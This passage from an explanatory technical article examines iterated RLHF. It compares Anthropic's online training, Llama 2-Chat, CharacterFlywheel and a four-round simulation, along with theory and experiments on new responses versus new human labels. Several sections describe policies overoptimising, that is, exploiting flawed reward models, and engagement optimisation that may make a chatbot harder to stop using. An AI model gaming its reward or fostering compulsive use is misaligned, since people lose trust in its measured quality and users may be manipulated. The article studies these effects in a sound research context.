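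After one version overfitted its reward model, the team also limited how much each new version should appear to improve. The reward model should score the new version's responses above the old version's less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. In effect, this limits the size of a round by reward model score instead of KL divergence. The limit is a rule of thumb, and a later version, V14, reached 68.1% on user traffic and still increased engagement.

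### Starting again or continuing

A fresh start discards the faults that a policy learned from an old reward model and restores the variety of responses that reinforcement learning had reduced. But faults can return through the training data. If the last version's selected responses all contain needless apologies, a new model trained on them will apologise needlessly too, unless the updated reward model has filtered those responses out.

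The other drawback is computation, because each new policy has to relearn what the last one had learned. In the periodic schedule that Asghari and colleagues tested, every round trains a policy on all the prompts collected so far. Splitting a project into n equal rounds then takes (n + 1)/2 times as much policy training as going through the prompts once, or 4.5 times as much for 8 rounds and 40.5 times as much for 80. Continuing from the last policy avoids this, which makes very short rounds practical.

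A team that continues training from the last policy must choose which model the KL penalty measures distance from. Using the original model holds back every later round, while using the last policy lets small moves add up quickly. If scores are normally distributed and the reward model stays the same, the square roots of the KL divergences add. Four rounds of 4 nats each would then take the policy (4 × √4)² = 64 nats from where it began, rather than the 16 nats given by adding the divergences directly.

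A moving reference is a compromise. Asghari and colleagues use an "anchor", a running average of the policy's parameters:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy

If η is 0.99, the anchor moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually go. Nie and colleagues also use a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints as their anchor. But each version starts again from Llama 3.1, so the drift doesn't build up over the whole project.

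The anchor alone doesn't make continued training safe. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Fixing the update itself worked better than going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate to delay it. Their update pushes a response up or down according to p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted chance that it beats the other response in its pair. If p is 0.8 for one response, the pushes are +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for the other. The fix adds a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both pushes. They don't explain why it works. One possibility is that pushing a response down frees probability that can go to any other text, including nonsense, so slightly stronger upward pushes help.

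*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests a compromise between continuing from the last policy and restarting from the supervised model, in which each round starts from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. Putting more weight on the end parameters keeps more of what the policy learned, including its mistakes. In simulation, averaging recovered from overoptimisation better than continuing did, but restarting was the most robust.

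## How much the rounds improved the models

A new version of a model can beat the last one for many reasons besides fresh comparisons, such as more data, better training settings, more careful annotators or a new feature. To isolate the effect of the rounds, a team would train two policies in the same way on equal numbers of comparisons by the same people. One set of comparisons would cover only the initial policy's responses, and the team would collect the other in rounds. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this test in 2019. The policy with later labels won 71% of votes, according to one of the two figures in their paper. Anthropic ran a similar test. Meta's two projects mostly measured progress from one version to the next, which shows whether the models improved but not why.

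### Anthropic's online and static models

Bai and colleagues compared their final online policies with policies trained only on the static dataset, which contained the comparisons from the distilled model and from rejection sampling. They fitted Elo scores to the choices of crowdworkers, who chatted with two models at a time and clearly preferred the online ones.

The researchers dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker was unsure, so these Elo scores leave out near-ties, which makes any lead look larger. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 25. Without the ties, it has won 60% of comparisons, a lead of 70 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win would give 57.5%, a lead of 53 points.

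Bai and colleagues point out that the online models also had other advantages. They learned from about 20% more comparisons, PPO made four passes over each batch of their responses instead of one, and their preference model could read 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024. The extra comparisons probably mattered least, since the formula for preference model accuracy predicts a gain of only 0.3 points from them. The other two changes could account for more of the lead.

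Some of Anthropic's other results don't measure the effect of the rounds. The RLHF models that did better than the original ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, were trained only on static data. Crowdworkers also preferred the online model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. That indicates how good the final model was but not how much the later rounds added, and Bai and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to real tasks.

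### Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data

Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to rule out data volume and training settings as causes of the improvement. They trained one preference model on the base dataset of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, all between responses from the distilled model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each preference model, for helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on the mixture.

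This is the best evidence from any of the human-labelled chat projects that newer comparisons are more useful than an equal number of old ones. The test was also fairly demanding, because the mixture replaced two thirds of the base data with new comparisons, whereas real projects add new comparisons to the old ones.

But a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning, and those comparisons might account for most of the improvement. Training another policy on 22,000 base and 22,000 rejection-sampling comparisons would have shown how much the online data added. The mixture was also more varied than the base data, which came from a single model.

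The prompts differed too, because each run took its reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons and added some that a model had written. The prompts for the policy trained on the mixture therefore included later conversations, which contained better replies from the assistant. A test at Meta, described below, suggests that the age of the prompts can matter a good deal even when the starting model is the same.

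The change in crowdworkers over the project also complicates the result, because the later comparisons may have been better labelled as well as newer. The people who judged the two policies at the end may have had tastes closer to those of the later labellers, in which case the policy trained on the mixture would have matched the judges' tastes more closely. Anthropic could have separated these effects by asking its later crowdworkers to relabel some of the base pairs.

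### Predicted gains and actual ones

Anthropic's preference model greatly overestimated how much the company's online policies improved during training. Bai and colleagues used it to score each snapshot's responses to held-out prompts, converted the scores to Elo points, and compared these predictions with Elo scores based on crowdworkers' choices.

One is that the conversations were different. On a held-out prompt, the snapshot wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' chats the models under test had written all the earlier replies too.

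Differences in score also may not add up. If A scores two points above B and B scores two points above C, the preference model predicts that people will pick A over C 98% of the time. Even if people pick A over B and B over C 88% of the time, as the two-point gaps predict, they may pick A over C less than 98% of the time. This matters for any measurement that adds up small gains over a long project.

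The remaining reason is that the preference model may simply have overrated the policy's responses.

To separate these causes, the researchers used the preference model to score the actual chats from the crowdworker tests. The predicted gains shrank considerably, so the difference in conversations explained a significant part of the discrepancy. They then recalculated the Elo ratings using only which reply the preference model ranked higher in each pair, not the size of the scores, but this made little difference. Even on the same chats, the preference model predicted more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

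A rising reward model score is therefore poor evidence of how much a policy has improved, even when people agree that it has. This makes Llama 2-Chat's improvement hard to measure, because much of the evidence comparing its successive versions consists of these scores.

### Llama 2-Chat from V1 to V5

Meta tracked successive versions of Llama 2-Chat by how often they beat ChatGPT on a fixed set of prompts, 1,586 for safety and 584 for helpfulness. The win rate passed 50% on both after RLHF-V3, as scored by Meta's own reward models. *Llama 2* acknowledges that these reward models may favour Meta's model. Meta had trained them on comparisons of Llama 2-Chat's responses, and had trained Llama 2-Chat to score well on them.

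Meta also used its latest reward models to choose among candidate models at each stage. The highest score among the candidates tends to be partly luck, just like the highest score among many responses.

The team checked the reward models in two ways. Three annotators rated a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and answers with higher ratings got higher reward scores on average. The team also scored its language models with a more general reward model trained on open datasets, and saw no sign that these scores were diverging from those of Meta's own reward models. The team suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence. However, Meta's reward models were also trained partly on the open datasets, so the second check wasn't fully independent.

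The team also used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, showing it responses from Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT in random order. The latest version of Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave it. In a separate test, GPT-4's choices matched those of Meta's annotators on only 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of safety comparisons, so it was far from a perfect substitute for people. The set of helpfulness prompts was also small, which gives each win rate a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small change from one version to the next could be due to chance.

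The human evaluation gave a closer result. On more than 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Leaving out ties, it won 52.6%, equivalent to a lead of about 18 Elo points. If each prompt counts as one verdict, the standard error of that win rate is about one percentage point, so Llama 2-Chat was probably slightly ahead on prompts of this kind.

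The raters often disagreed, especially when two models were closely matched, as these two were. *Llama 2* also notes that the prompts included no coding or reasoning and raters judged only the last reply of each conversation. Both models received the same system prompt, which Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat.

Llama 2-Chat evidently had a smaller lead when people judged the responses than when GPT-4 did, perhaps because the prompts were different. Random errors by GPT-4 are a less likely explanation, because they would pull the win rate towards 50% and so shrink the lead. Something about Llama 2-Chat's style may also have raised its win rate more with GPT-4 as the judge than with people.

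None of this shows how much the new comparisons contributed, because Meta didn't train a version of Llama 2-Chat without them. Such a version, put through the same number of rounds of rejection sampling against the first reward model, would probably have improved for a while too. Meta also kept changing its methods, for example by adding PPO after V4.

It also introduced Ghost Attention after V3, a fine-tuning technique that helps a model keep following an instruction, such as to play a character, throughout a conversation. In one test, models without it recalled details of the instruction 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth, while models with it recalled them every time up to the twentieth. A user would notice that improvement, but it didn't depend on a new batch of comparisons.

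### CharacterFlywheel before its launch

Nie and colleagues had people compare their early versions with each other and with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. Each new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time against the version immediately before it.

These figures are consistent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model whose win rate against the same opponent rises from 37.4% to 46.2% has gained 63 Elo points. If that gain were spread evenly over the four updates from V3 to V7, each version would beat the previous one 52.3% of the time. An improvement that small is barely visible after one round, so a team that tested each new version only against the last could easily have concluded that some rounds had achieved nothing, even though the improvement over several rounds was clear.

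The team's reward model predicted larger gains, with each version beating its predecessor between 53.6% and 57.6% of the time. Four updates of that size would have given V7 a win rate of 52% to 67% against GPT-4o, but people still preferred GPT-4o. This is the same kind of error as in Anthropic's test, and adding up the predictions over several rounds compounds it.

Other measurements moved in both directions, but instruction violations and false refusals both became less common. In mildly adversarial chats, the rate at which characters broke their instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% for V8. On a broader set of chats, it fell from about 27% for V1 to 16% for V15. Annotators had flagged these violations and rewritten the offending replies, so the model received examples of correct replies as well as comparisons. False refusals in user conversations fell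 from over 20% to under 5%.

General abilities declined. The table compares V7 with Llama 3 70B, which Nie and colleagues say they fine-tuned to make V7. All figures are percentages.

| Test | What it covers | Llama 3 70B | V7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 50.5 |
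| MBPP | Short programs | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 46.7 | 39.3 |

Nie and colleagues report the rise in instruction following, from 59.2% to 84.8%, as one of their main results. The later score is slightly below that of the original model, Llama 3 70B, so the rounds seem to have recovered an ability that the earliest versions had lost.

### CharacterFlywheel's tests on users

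After the public launch, Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test on each new version. They randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. Random assignment makes this the most reliable way to tell whether people used one version more than another.

The team measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the fraction of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the product, averaged over all users in a group. Depth counts only users who engaged at all:

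depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged

Seven of the eight versions beat the one before them in both breadth and depth, although not every gain was statistically significant. The exception was V12, which overfitted its reward model. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. V14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and gained 11.2% in depth. V11 gained 4.47% in breadth and 18.2% in depth.

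These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't specify what counts as engagement, so nobody outside Meta can convert them into messages or minutes. Depth alone can also mislead, because a new model may change who engages. For example, suppose 500 people engage for an average of ten minutes each. If a better model keeps their average the same and attracts another 100 people for two minutes each, total engagement rises from 5,000 minutes to 5,200, but depth falls from 10 minutes to 8.7. Conversely, a model that drove away casual users could raise depth. This is less of a concern when breadth and depth rise together, as they did for V11 and V14.

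A larger difficulty is that each test compared two complete products. V9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. V10 sent images without being asked, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, partly because of other changes. Some developers would hope for gains of about this size from a new round of training. The team estimates that switching from online DPO to GRPO also helped.

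One of the team's A/B tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the loop. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The team reports no confidence intervals for this test, but the gain in depth is more than half as large as the biggest gain from any whole version.

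This supports training on recent conversations, but it doesn't show that people need to label them. The experiment changed the prompts for reinforcement learning, where the reward model supplies the scores. The newer conversations may have differed in other ways, such as which characters were popular or whether they contained images.

Multiplying the gains from all the versions would give an accurate total only if each improvement lasted beyond its test week and added fully to the others. Some of the first week's interest in a new model may wear off, particularly if it has a new feature. Nie and colleagues show overall engagement rising over the nine months after launch, but they say this wasn't entirely due to the model updates.

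They were also trying to increase engagement, so their tests measure whether they did. The A/B tests can't show whether a user comes back more often because a character is better company or because it is harder to stop talking to.

### Four rounds in simulation

Simulation makes it possible to repeat a whole multi-round project under controlled conditions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses AlpacaFarm, a framework for studying RLHF with simulated feedback that includes a public collection of 52,000 instructions. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters provides the feedback in place of people. The reward models trained on that feedback have 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy has 410 million.

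In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the small reward model and the gold model. The gold model stayed the same throughout, so its scores from different rounds are comparable.

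The researchers ran four rounds for each method and repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds. A four-round run took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours to score the results. Anthropic and Meta could not have repeated their human-labelled projects eight times to see how much the results varied by chance.

The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward. This was too little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model in the first round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score collapsed and became negative while the small reward model continued to give high scores.

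By the fourth round, the gap between the two scores was much narrower. When training started afresh each round, every way of combining the comparisons kept the gold score positive, even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

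The average score can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. The researchers therefore compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions became more alike as the policy trained, then moved apart at high KL divergence. They moved apart fastest in the first round, so the later reward models still failed at high KL divergence, but more gradually.

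The researchers varied three choices that every team using the loop has to make.

| Choice | Options | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The newest 1,000; a sample of 1,000 from all rounds; all comparisons so far | All comparisons did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the newest alone. |
| Which reward the policy trains against | The newest reward model; the mean or the lowest score from all of them; one model with their averaged parameters | With the 70-million-parameter reward models, combining them brought little benefit. With the larger ones, using the mean or lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth round. |
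| Where the policy starts | The supervised model; the last policy; an average of the last policy's parameters before and after training | The supervised model was the most reliable. |

Keeping every comparison helped partly because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, that model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. When the total stayed at 1,000, including older rounds helped only slightly.

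The option that used only the newest comparisons is also a cleaner version of Anthropic's controlled test. In both the first and fourth rounds, the reward model was trained on 1,000 choices from the same judge and the policy started from the same supervised model, so only the responses being compared had changed. The fourth-round policy did significantly better and avoided the collapse at high KL divergence. The researchers had only four seeds for this configuration, compared with eight for the others, but the result is good evidence that comparisons of a newer policy's responses improve a reward model even when the number of comparisons stays the same.

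### Bad starts and levelling off

When each round continued training the last policy, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round, even when their reward model trained on a sample of the comparisons. According to the researchers, the continued policy failed because so much training had left it with too narrow a range of responses for further training to change much.

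Starting from averaged parameters gave steady improvement on average across seeds. But in individual runs that had overoptimised badly, this method didn't rescue the policy either. A real project gets only one run, so the risk of a bad run matters as much as the average result. The researchers think this method might eventually match restarting, since it did much better with larger reward models.

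Levelling off after three rounds doesn't mean that the loop has reached its final state. The researchers discuss this using the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they will later have to predict. In these terms, a reward model is stable if the following steps lead back to the same model:

1. Train a policy against the reward model.
2. Collect comparisons on the new policy's responses.
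3. Retrain the reward model on those comparisons.

Repeated retraining is certain to approach such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, because when two responses score almost equally, a slight change in their scores can reverse which one the policy learns to write. So the rounds aren't guaranteed to converge.

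Three rounds is probably not a general limit. CharacterFlywheel's largest gain in breadth came with its fourteenth version. Meta was changing the product, the prompts and the training methods, whereas the simulation kept the judge, the model sizes and the kind of instruction the same. Larger reward models raised the scores in the simulation, so the small ones' limited capacity may have caused some of the levelling off.

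The simulation may also exaggerate how much the rounds help. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a first reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons is weak, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, though they used different models and data. By contrast, Anthropic had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons before its first round of rejection sampling.

The simulated judge also makes the task easier. It is more consistent than people, and because it is itself a reward model, its preferences may be easier for another reward model to learn than a person's. The researchers treat its score as the true measure of quality, so if it overrates confident answers, a policy that learns to sound more confident will appear to improve, even if people would have preferred its earlier answers.

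## Whether the gain comes from new responses or new human labels

Each round of the loop gives the policy new responses to learn from and the reward model new human labels. A language model can write a thousand pairs of responses in minutes, but a person who spent two minutes comparing each pair would need more than 30 hours to label them. If new responses account for most of the gain, a team could run many rounds and collect labels only once.

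Some methods generate new responses during training but use no human input after it starts. In *RLHF Workflow*, a fixed reward model labels each round's new responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model picks the better of two new responses at every training step. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), people instead correct selected labels in an existing dataset, which adds human labels without generating new responses.

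| | Human judgement stays frozen | People give new judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy learns from old responses** | DPO on a fixed dataset | Targeted correction of labels in an existing dataset |
| **Policy learns from its own new responses** | PPO against a fixed reward model; rounds labelled by a fixed reward model; online AI feedback | Anthropic's online stage; Llama 2-Chat; CharacterFlywheel |

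PPO against a fixed reward model is in the bottom row because the policy generates new responses throughout training, even in a project with only one round. Online AI feedback is harder to place. The AI judge evaluates every new response, but any information it has about human preferences comes from its earlier training, so the process adds no new human judgement.

### What the theory predicts

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks an action and gets feedback only on that action. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the feedback is a choice between two responses. The goal is to maximise the average true reward r*, which nobody observes directly, minus the KL penalty. The bandit is called "KL-regularised" because of this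 penalty.

The proofs assume that r* is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They also assume that prompts always come from the same distribution and that a team can compute the best policy for any estimate of the reward.

A comparison gives information only about the features on which the two responses differ. Suppose the features are accuracy and length. If both responses in every pair are equally long, the labels reveal nothing about how people value length, however many labels there are. The theory measures this with a matrix Σ, which adds up the feature differences z of all past pairs:

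Σ = λI + sum of z zᵀ

uncertainty about a new difference v = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. If λ = 1 and the data contain 9,999 pairs that differ by one unit in accuracy but not in length, the uncertainty about one unit of accuracy is 0.01, while the uncertainty about one unit of length is still 1. Adding just 99 pairs that differ only by one unit in length would reduce the length uncertainty to 0.1.

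For a fixed dataset, Xiong and colleagues give a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is proportional to the uncertainty about the average feature difference between the best policy and a reference policy. It requires pessimistic learning, which marks down policies whose estimated reward is uncertain. Pessimistic learning also guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference, whatever the data. But the bound is weak if the best policy differs from the reference in ways the data don't cover.

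Ye and colleagues reach a similar result without the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that the true preferences are among a finite set of candidates. Their limit on the shortfall is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how much larger errors can be on the best policy's responses than on the dataset. If C is 100 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

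They argue that C is probably enormous for language models. During Anthropic's training, the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the starting model averaged more than e²⁵, or about 72 billion. In their own test, the KL divergence between two of Google's Gemma chat models was 456 nats. But these figures measure changes in exact wording, while C depends on errors in predicting preferences. A policy could reword all its answers without changing anything people care about, so the figures show only that C could be enormous.

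If the learner can ask for labels during training, the guarantee no longer depends on C. In each round, one response comes from the best policy found so far. The other comes from a policy that differs from the first where the learner is most uncertain, but stays fairly close to it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each are enough for at least one round's policy to come within ε of the optimal policy.

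This works because labeling a pair of responses that differ in an unfamiliar way reduces the uncertainty about pairs that differ in similar ways. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma which implies that, with ten features and λ = 1, the uncertainty about the next pair can exceed 0.5 at most 228 times, however long the project runs. A team that keeps collecting labels can get them on the policy's current responses as it changes, whereas a fixed dataset requires guessing in advance which responses the best policy will write.

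The guarantee requires new judgements from the people whose preferences matter. Labels from a reward model trained on the old comparisons add no information about r*, however many new pairs there are. So this theory supports the bottom-right cell of the table and gives no reason to expect a gain from new responses alone.

The theory also leaves out several practical problems. Real labellers change between rounds, and neural networks have no simple formula for uncertainty. The theory assumes that some reward model fits human judgement exactly, so it doesn't address the problem Ackermann and colleagues raised, that the best imperfect reward model depends on which responses it has to score.

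Ye and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated judge, using the best of four responses instead of calculating uncertainty. After three rounds with new labels, the policy beat one trained on a fixed dataset 78% of the time. By their description, the judge also picked the best of the four, so the online policy benefited from more of the judge's decisions per prompt.

### New responses with a frozen judge

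New responses help even without new labels, at least compared with training directly on a fixed dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies in two ways from the same comparisons. The offline policies learned directly from the comparisons. The online policies learned from their own new responses, judged by a preference model trained on those comparisons. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected responses. An 11-billion-parameter model, rather than people, labeled the original comparisons and judged the results.

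The online policies reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers tuned the settings for the offline method but not for the online one, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the offline policies. Both methods started from the same labels, so the online policies can't have had more information about the judge's preferences.

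One possible explanation was that the online policies had trained on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the shuffled data. This closed little of the gap on three of the four datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy seems to need responses close to its current outputs, but they don't have to come from its latest version.

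Better responses didn't solve the problem either. The final online policy wrote both responses in every pair, and the simulated judge labelled them directly. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, even though the data combined good responses with new labels. A dataset of responses close to those of the starting model did help.

Offline policies were also better than online policies at ranking responses but worse at writing them. They ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly. One reason may be that losses like DPO's depend only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss improves even though the policy now writes both less often. The lost probability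 goes to other responses, which may not be in the dataset. Online training gives the policy feedback on these responses when it generates them.

This benefit comes from better optimisation, which the bandit theory leaves out because it assumes that a team can always compute the best policy. PPO already provides this benefit in the first round. Anthropic used PPO from the start, so the case for further rounds there depends more on new human judgements than it would for a team that had used only offline DPO.

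The gain from new responses without new human labels also runs out. The frozen preference model became less accurate as the online policies moved away from the original data, and those policies eventually overoptimised like the offline ones.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes training a full chat model over repeated rounds with a fixed reward model. The researchers first trained the reward model on a broad mix of public preference datasets, then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and the policy was trained with DPO on those pairs and the ones from earlier rounds.

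On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3% after iterated training. On Chat-Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1 in the same order. Iterating made much less difference to school mathematics, where the iterated model scored 80.7% and the offline one 79.8%.

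The project's researchers suggest that this works because a reward model usually generalises better to new responses than a policy does. Some of the gain could also come from the reward model's broad training data, if the offline model learned from a narrower set. A frozen reward model also has the same biases in every round. This one slightly favoured longer answers, and the trained policy's answers became much longer.

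### A language model as the judge

Guo and colleagues compared online AI feedback with offline DPO on human labels. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 they used. For the online feedback, the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between the policy's responses. Human raters then compared the results.

| Task | Online AI feedback better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
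| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online policy's responses were longer, which raters often like, but on summaries it also did better among responses of similar length.

These are large leads, but the experiment changed both the responses and the judge. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller judges, while the policy still learned from its own new responses. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the online policy beat offline DPO 82% of the time, according to Gemini Pro. With weaker judges, new responses were no better than old responses with human labels. The online policy won 47% of the time with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters saw a smaller difference in the PaLM 2-XS case, rating the online policy 3.41 out of 5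 for quality on average and the offline one 3.46.

A weak judge can still be useful. On helpfulness, PaLM 2-S trained with feedback from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59% of the time. This may be because choosing between two answers can be easier than writing a good one.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) finds that gains from AI feedback in open-source projects may arise because the judge is more capable than the model that wrote the supervised fine-tuning data. If so, some of the apparent benefit of feedback comes from learning from a stronger model, and better fine-tuning data might have provided the same benefit.

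Two experiments with AI judges come closer to isolating the effect of relying on old judgements. In one, Guo and colleagues trained another online policy using a reward model fitted to PaLM 2-L's preferences between old responses. Like the policy that PaLM 2-L judged directly, it learned from its own new responses. With Gemini Pro as the judge, it won less than 30% of the time against the directly judged policy.

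*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a similar result. Human raters preferred a policy trained on direct AI judgements to the supervised model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a reward model. The judge was the same model as the starting policy, so the gain can't come from a stronger judge. The paper attributes the difference partly to the reward model's "staleness".

Staleness is a plausible cause, but some of the loss could also arise because a reward model imitates its judge imperfectly, even on familiar responses. A third policy could separate the two effects if its reward model learned from the same number of AI judgements but retrained on the latest responses each round. If staleness is the main cause, this policy should close most of the gap.

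If these results carry over to human judges, people's verdicts on new responses should be more useful than scores from a frozen reward model. But replacing the AI judge with people at every step would be expensive. Guo and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 256,000 samples, more than eleven times the number of comparisons in Anthropic's whole online stage. A reward model makes human feedback affordable because it can reuse each judgement many times.

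### New prompts

In a multi-turn chat, a round can also change the prompts. In the CharacterFlywheel A/B test of prompts, Nie and colleagues got more engagement by training on conversations with the latest model than on those with earlier models.

In the table's terms, both models learned from their own new responses. But each prompt was a fixed conversation history that included replies from whichever model had been talking to the user. The model with older prompts therefore practised continuing conversations that current users might never have, such as ones full of stock phrases that later versions had dropped. Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to training on samples close to the current policy, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' findings on responses.

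A team can get this benefit cheaply, because collecting recent conversations doesn't require anyone to compare responses.

### Using fewer human labels

If people's judgements are valuable but expensive, a team can ask for them only where they are likely to change something. Xu and colleagues select pairs that a language model has probably labelled wrongly:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in the dataset.
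2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
4. They reverse the labels with which it disagrees most strongly, and send the next group to people.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

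In step 3, a label that conflicts with the reward model's prediction is more likely to be a mistake, because the reward model learns the general pattern in GPT-4o's labels.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% while using human labels for 6% of the data. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the supervised model. On Anthropic's data, the policy using targeted labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy using only human labels and 52.5% for one using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

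No people took part in the experiment, however. The "human" labels came from the public datasets, and the researchers had first reversed 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels because a reward model disagreed with them. The reversals probably corrected some errors, since policies trained on the changed labels did better. They also brought the labels closer to a reward model's predictions, which should make them easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators might disagree with one another most on the pairs that the method would send them.

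In a smaller version of the experiment, with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, accuracy on Anthropic's data started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% without human labels and 87.7% with them. But when the researchers added human labels without giving them extra weight or removing doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because the AI labels far outnumbered the human corrections. A team that adds a small batch of new comparisons to a large old dataset could have the same problem.

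The bandit theory suggests choosing pairs where the reward model's estimate of the score gap is most uncertain, rather than pairs where the estimated gap is close to zero. If thousands of similar comparisons have shown that people are evenly split, a near-zero estimate can be quite certain, and another label would add little information. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm also chooses comparisons by uncertainty.

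*RLHF Workflow* instead pairs the best response with the worst, as a rough way to make them differ. This gives DPO a clear example to learn from, but it may be a poor use of human labels, because a reward model learns little from choices it already predicts with confidence. Such pairs are worth showing to people mainly to check whether the reward model has become confidently wrong.

### Comparisons that would separate the effects

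Anthropic's controlled test and the four-round simulation give evidence about the bottom row of the table. In both, every policy trained on its own new responses, and the policies whose reward models had learned from newer comparisons did better. But neither experiment included a language model as an alternative judge of the same new responses.

None of the experiments in this section compares human labels with a language model's labels on equally new responses from the same policy. A team could do this by having both people and a strong language model label the same pairs of responses from its latest policy. It would then train a reward model on each set of labels, train a policy against each reward model, and ask a separate group of people to compare the policies. Because the prompts and responses would be the same, any difference between the policies would come from the labels or from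 chance.

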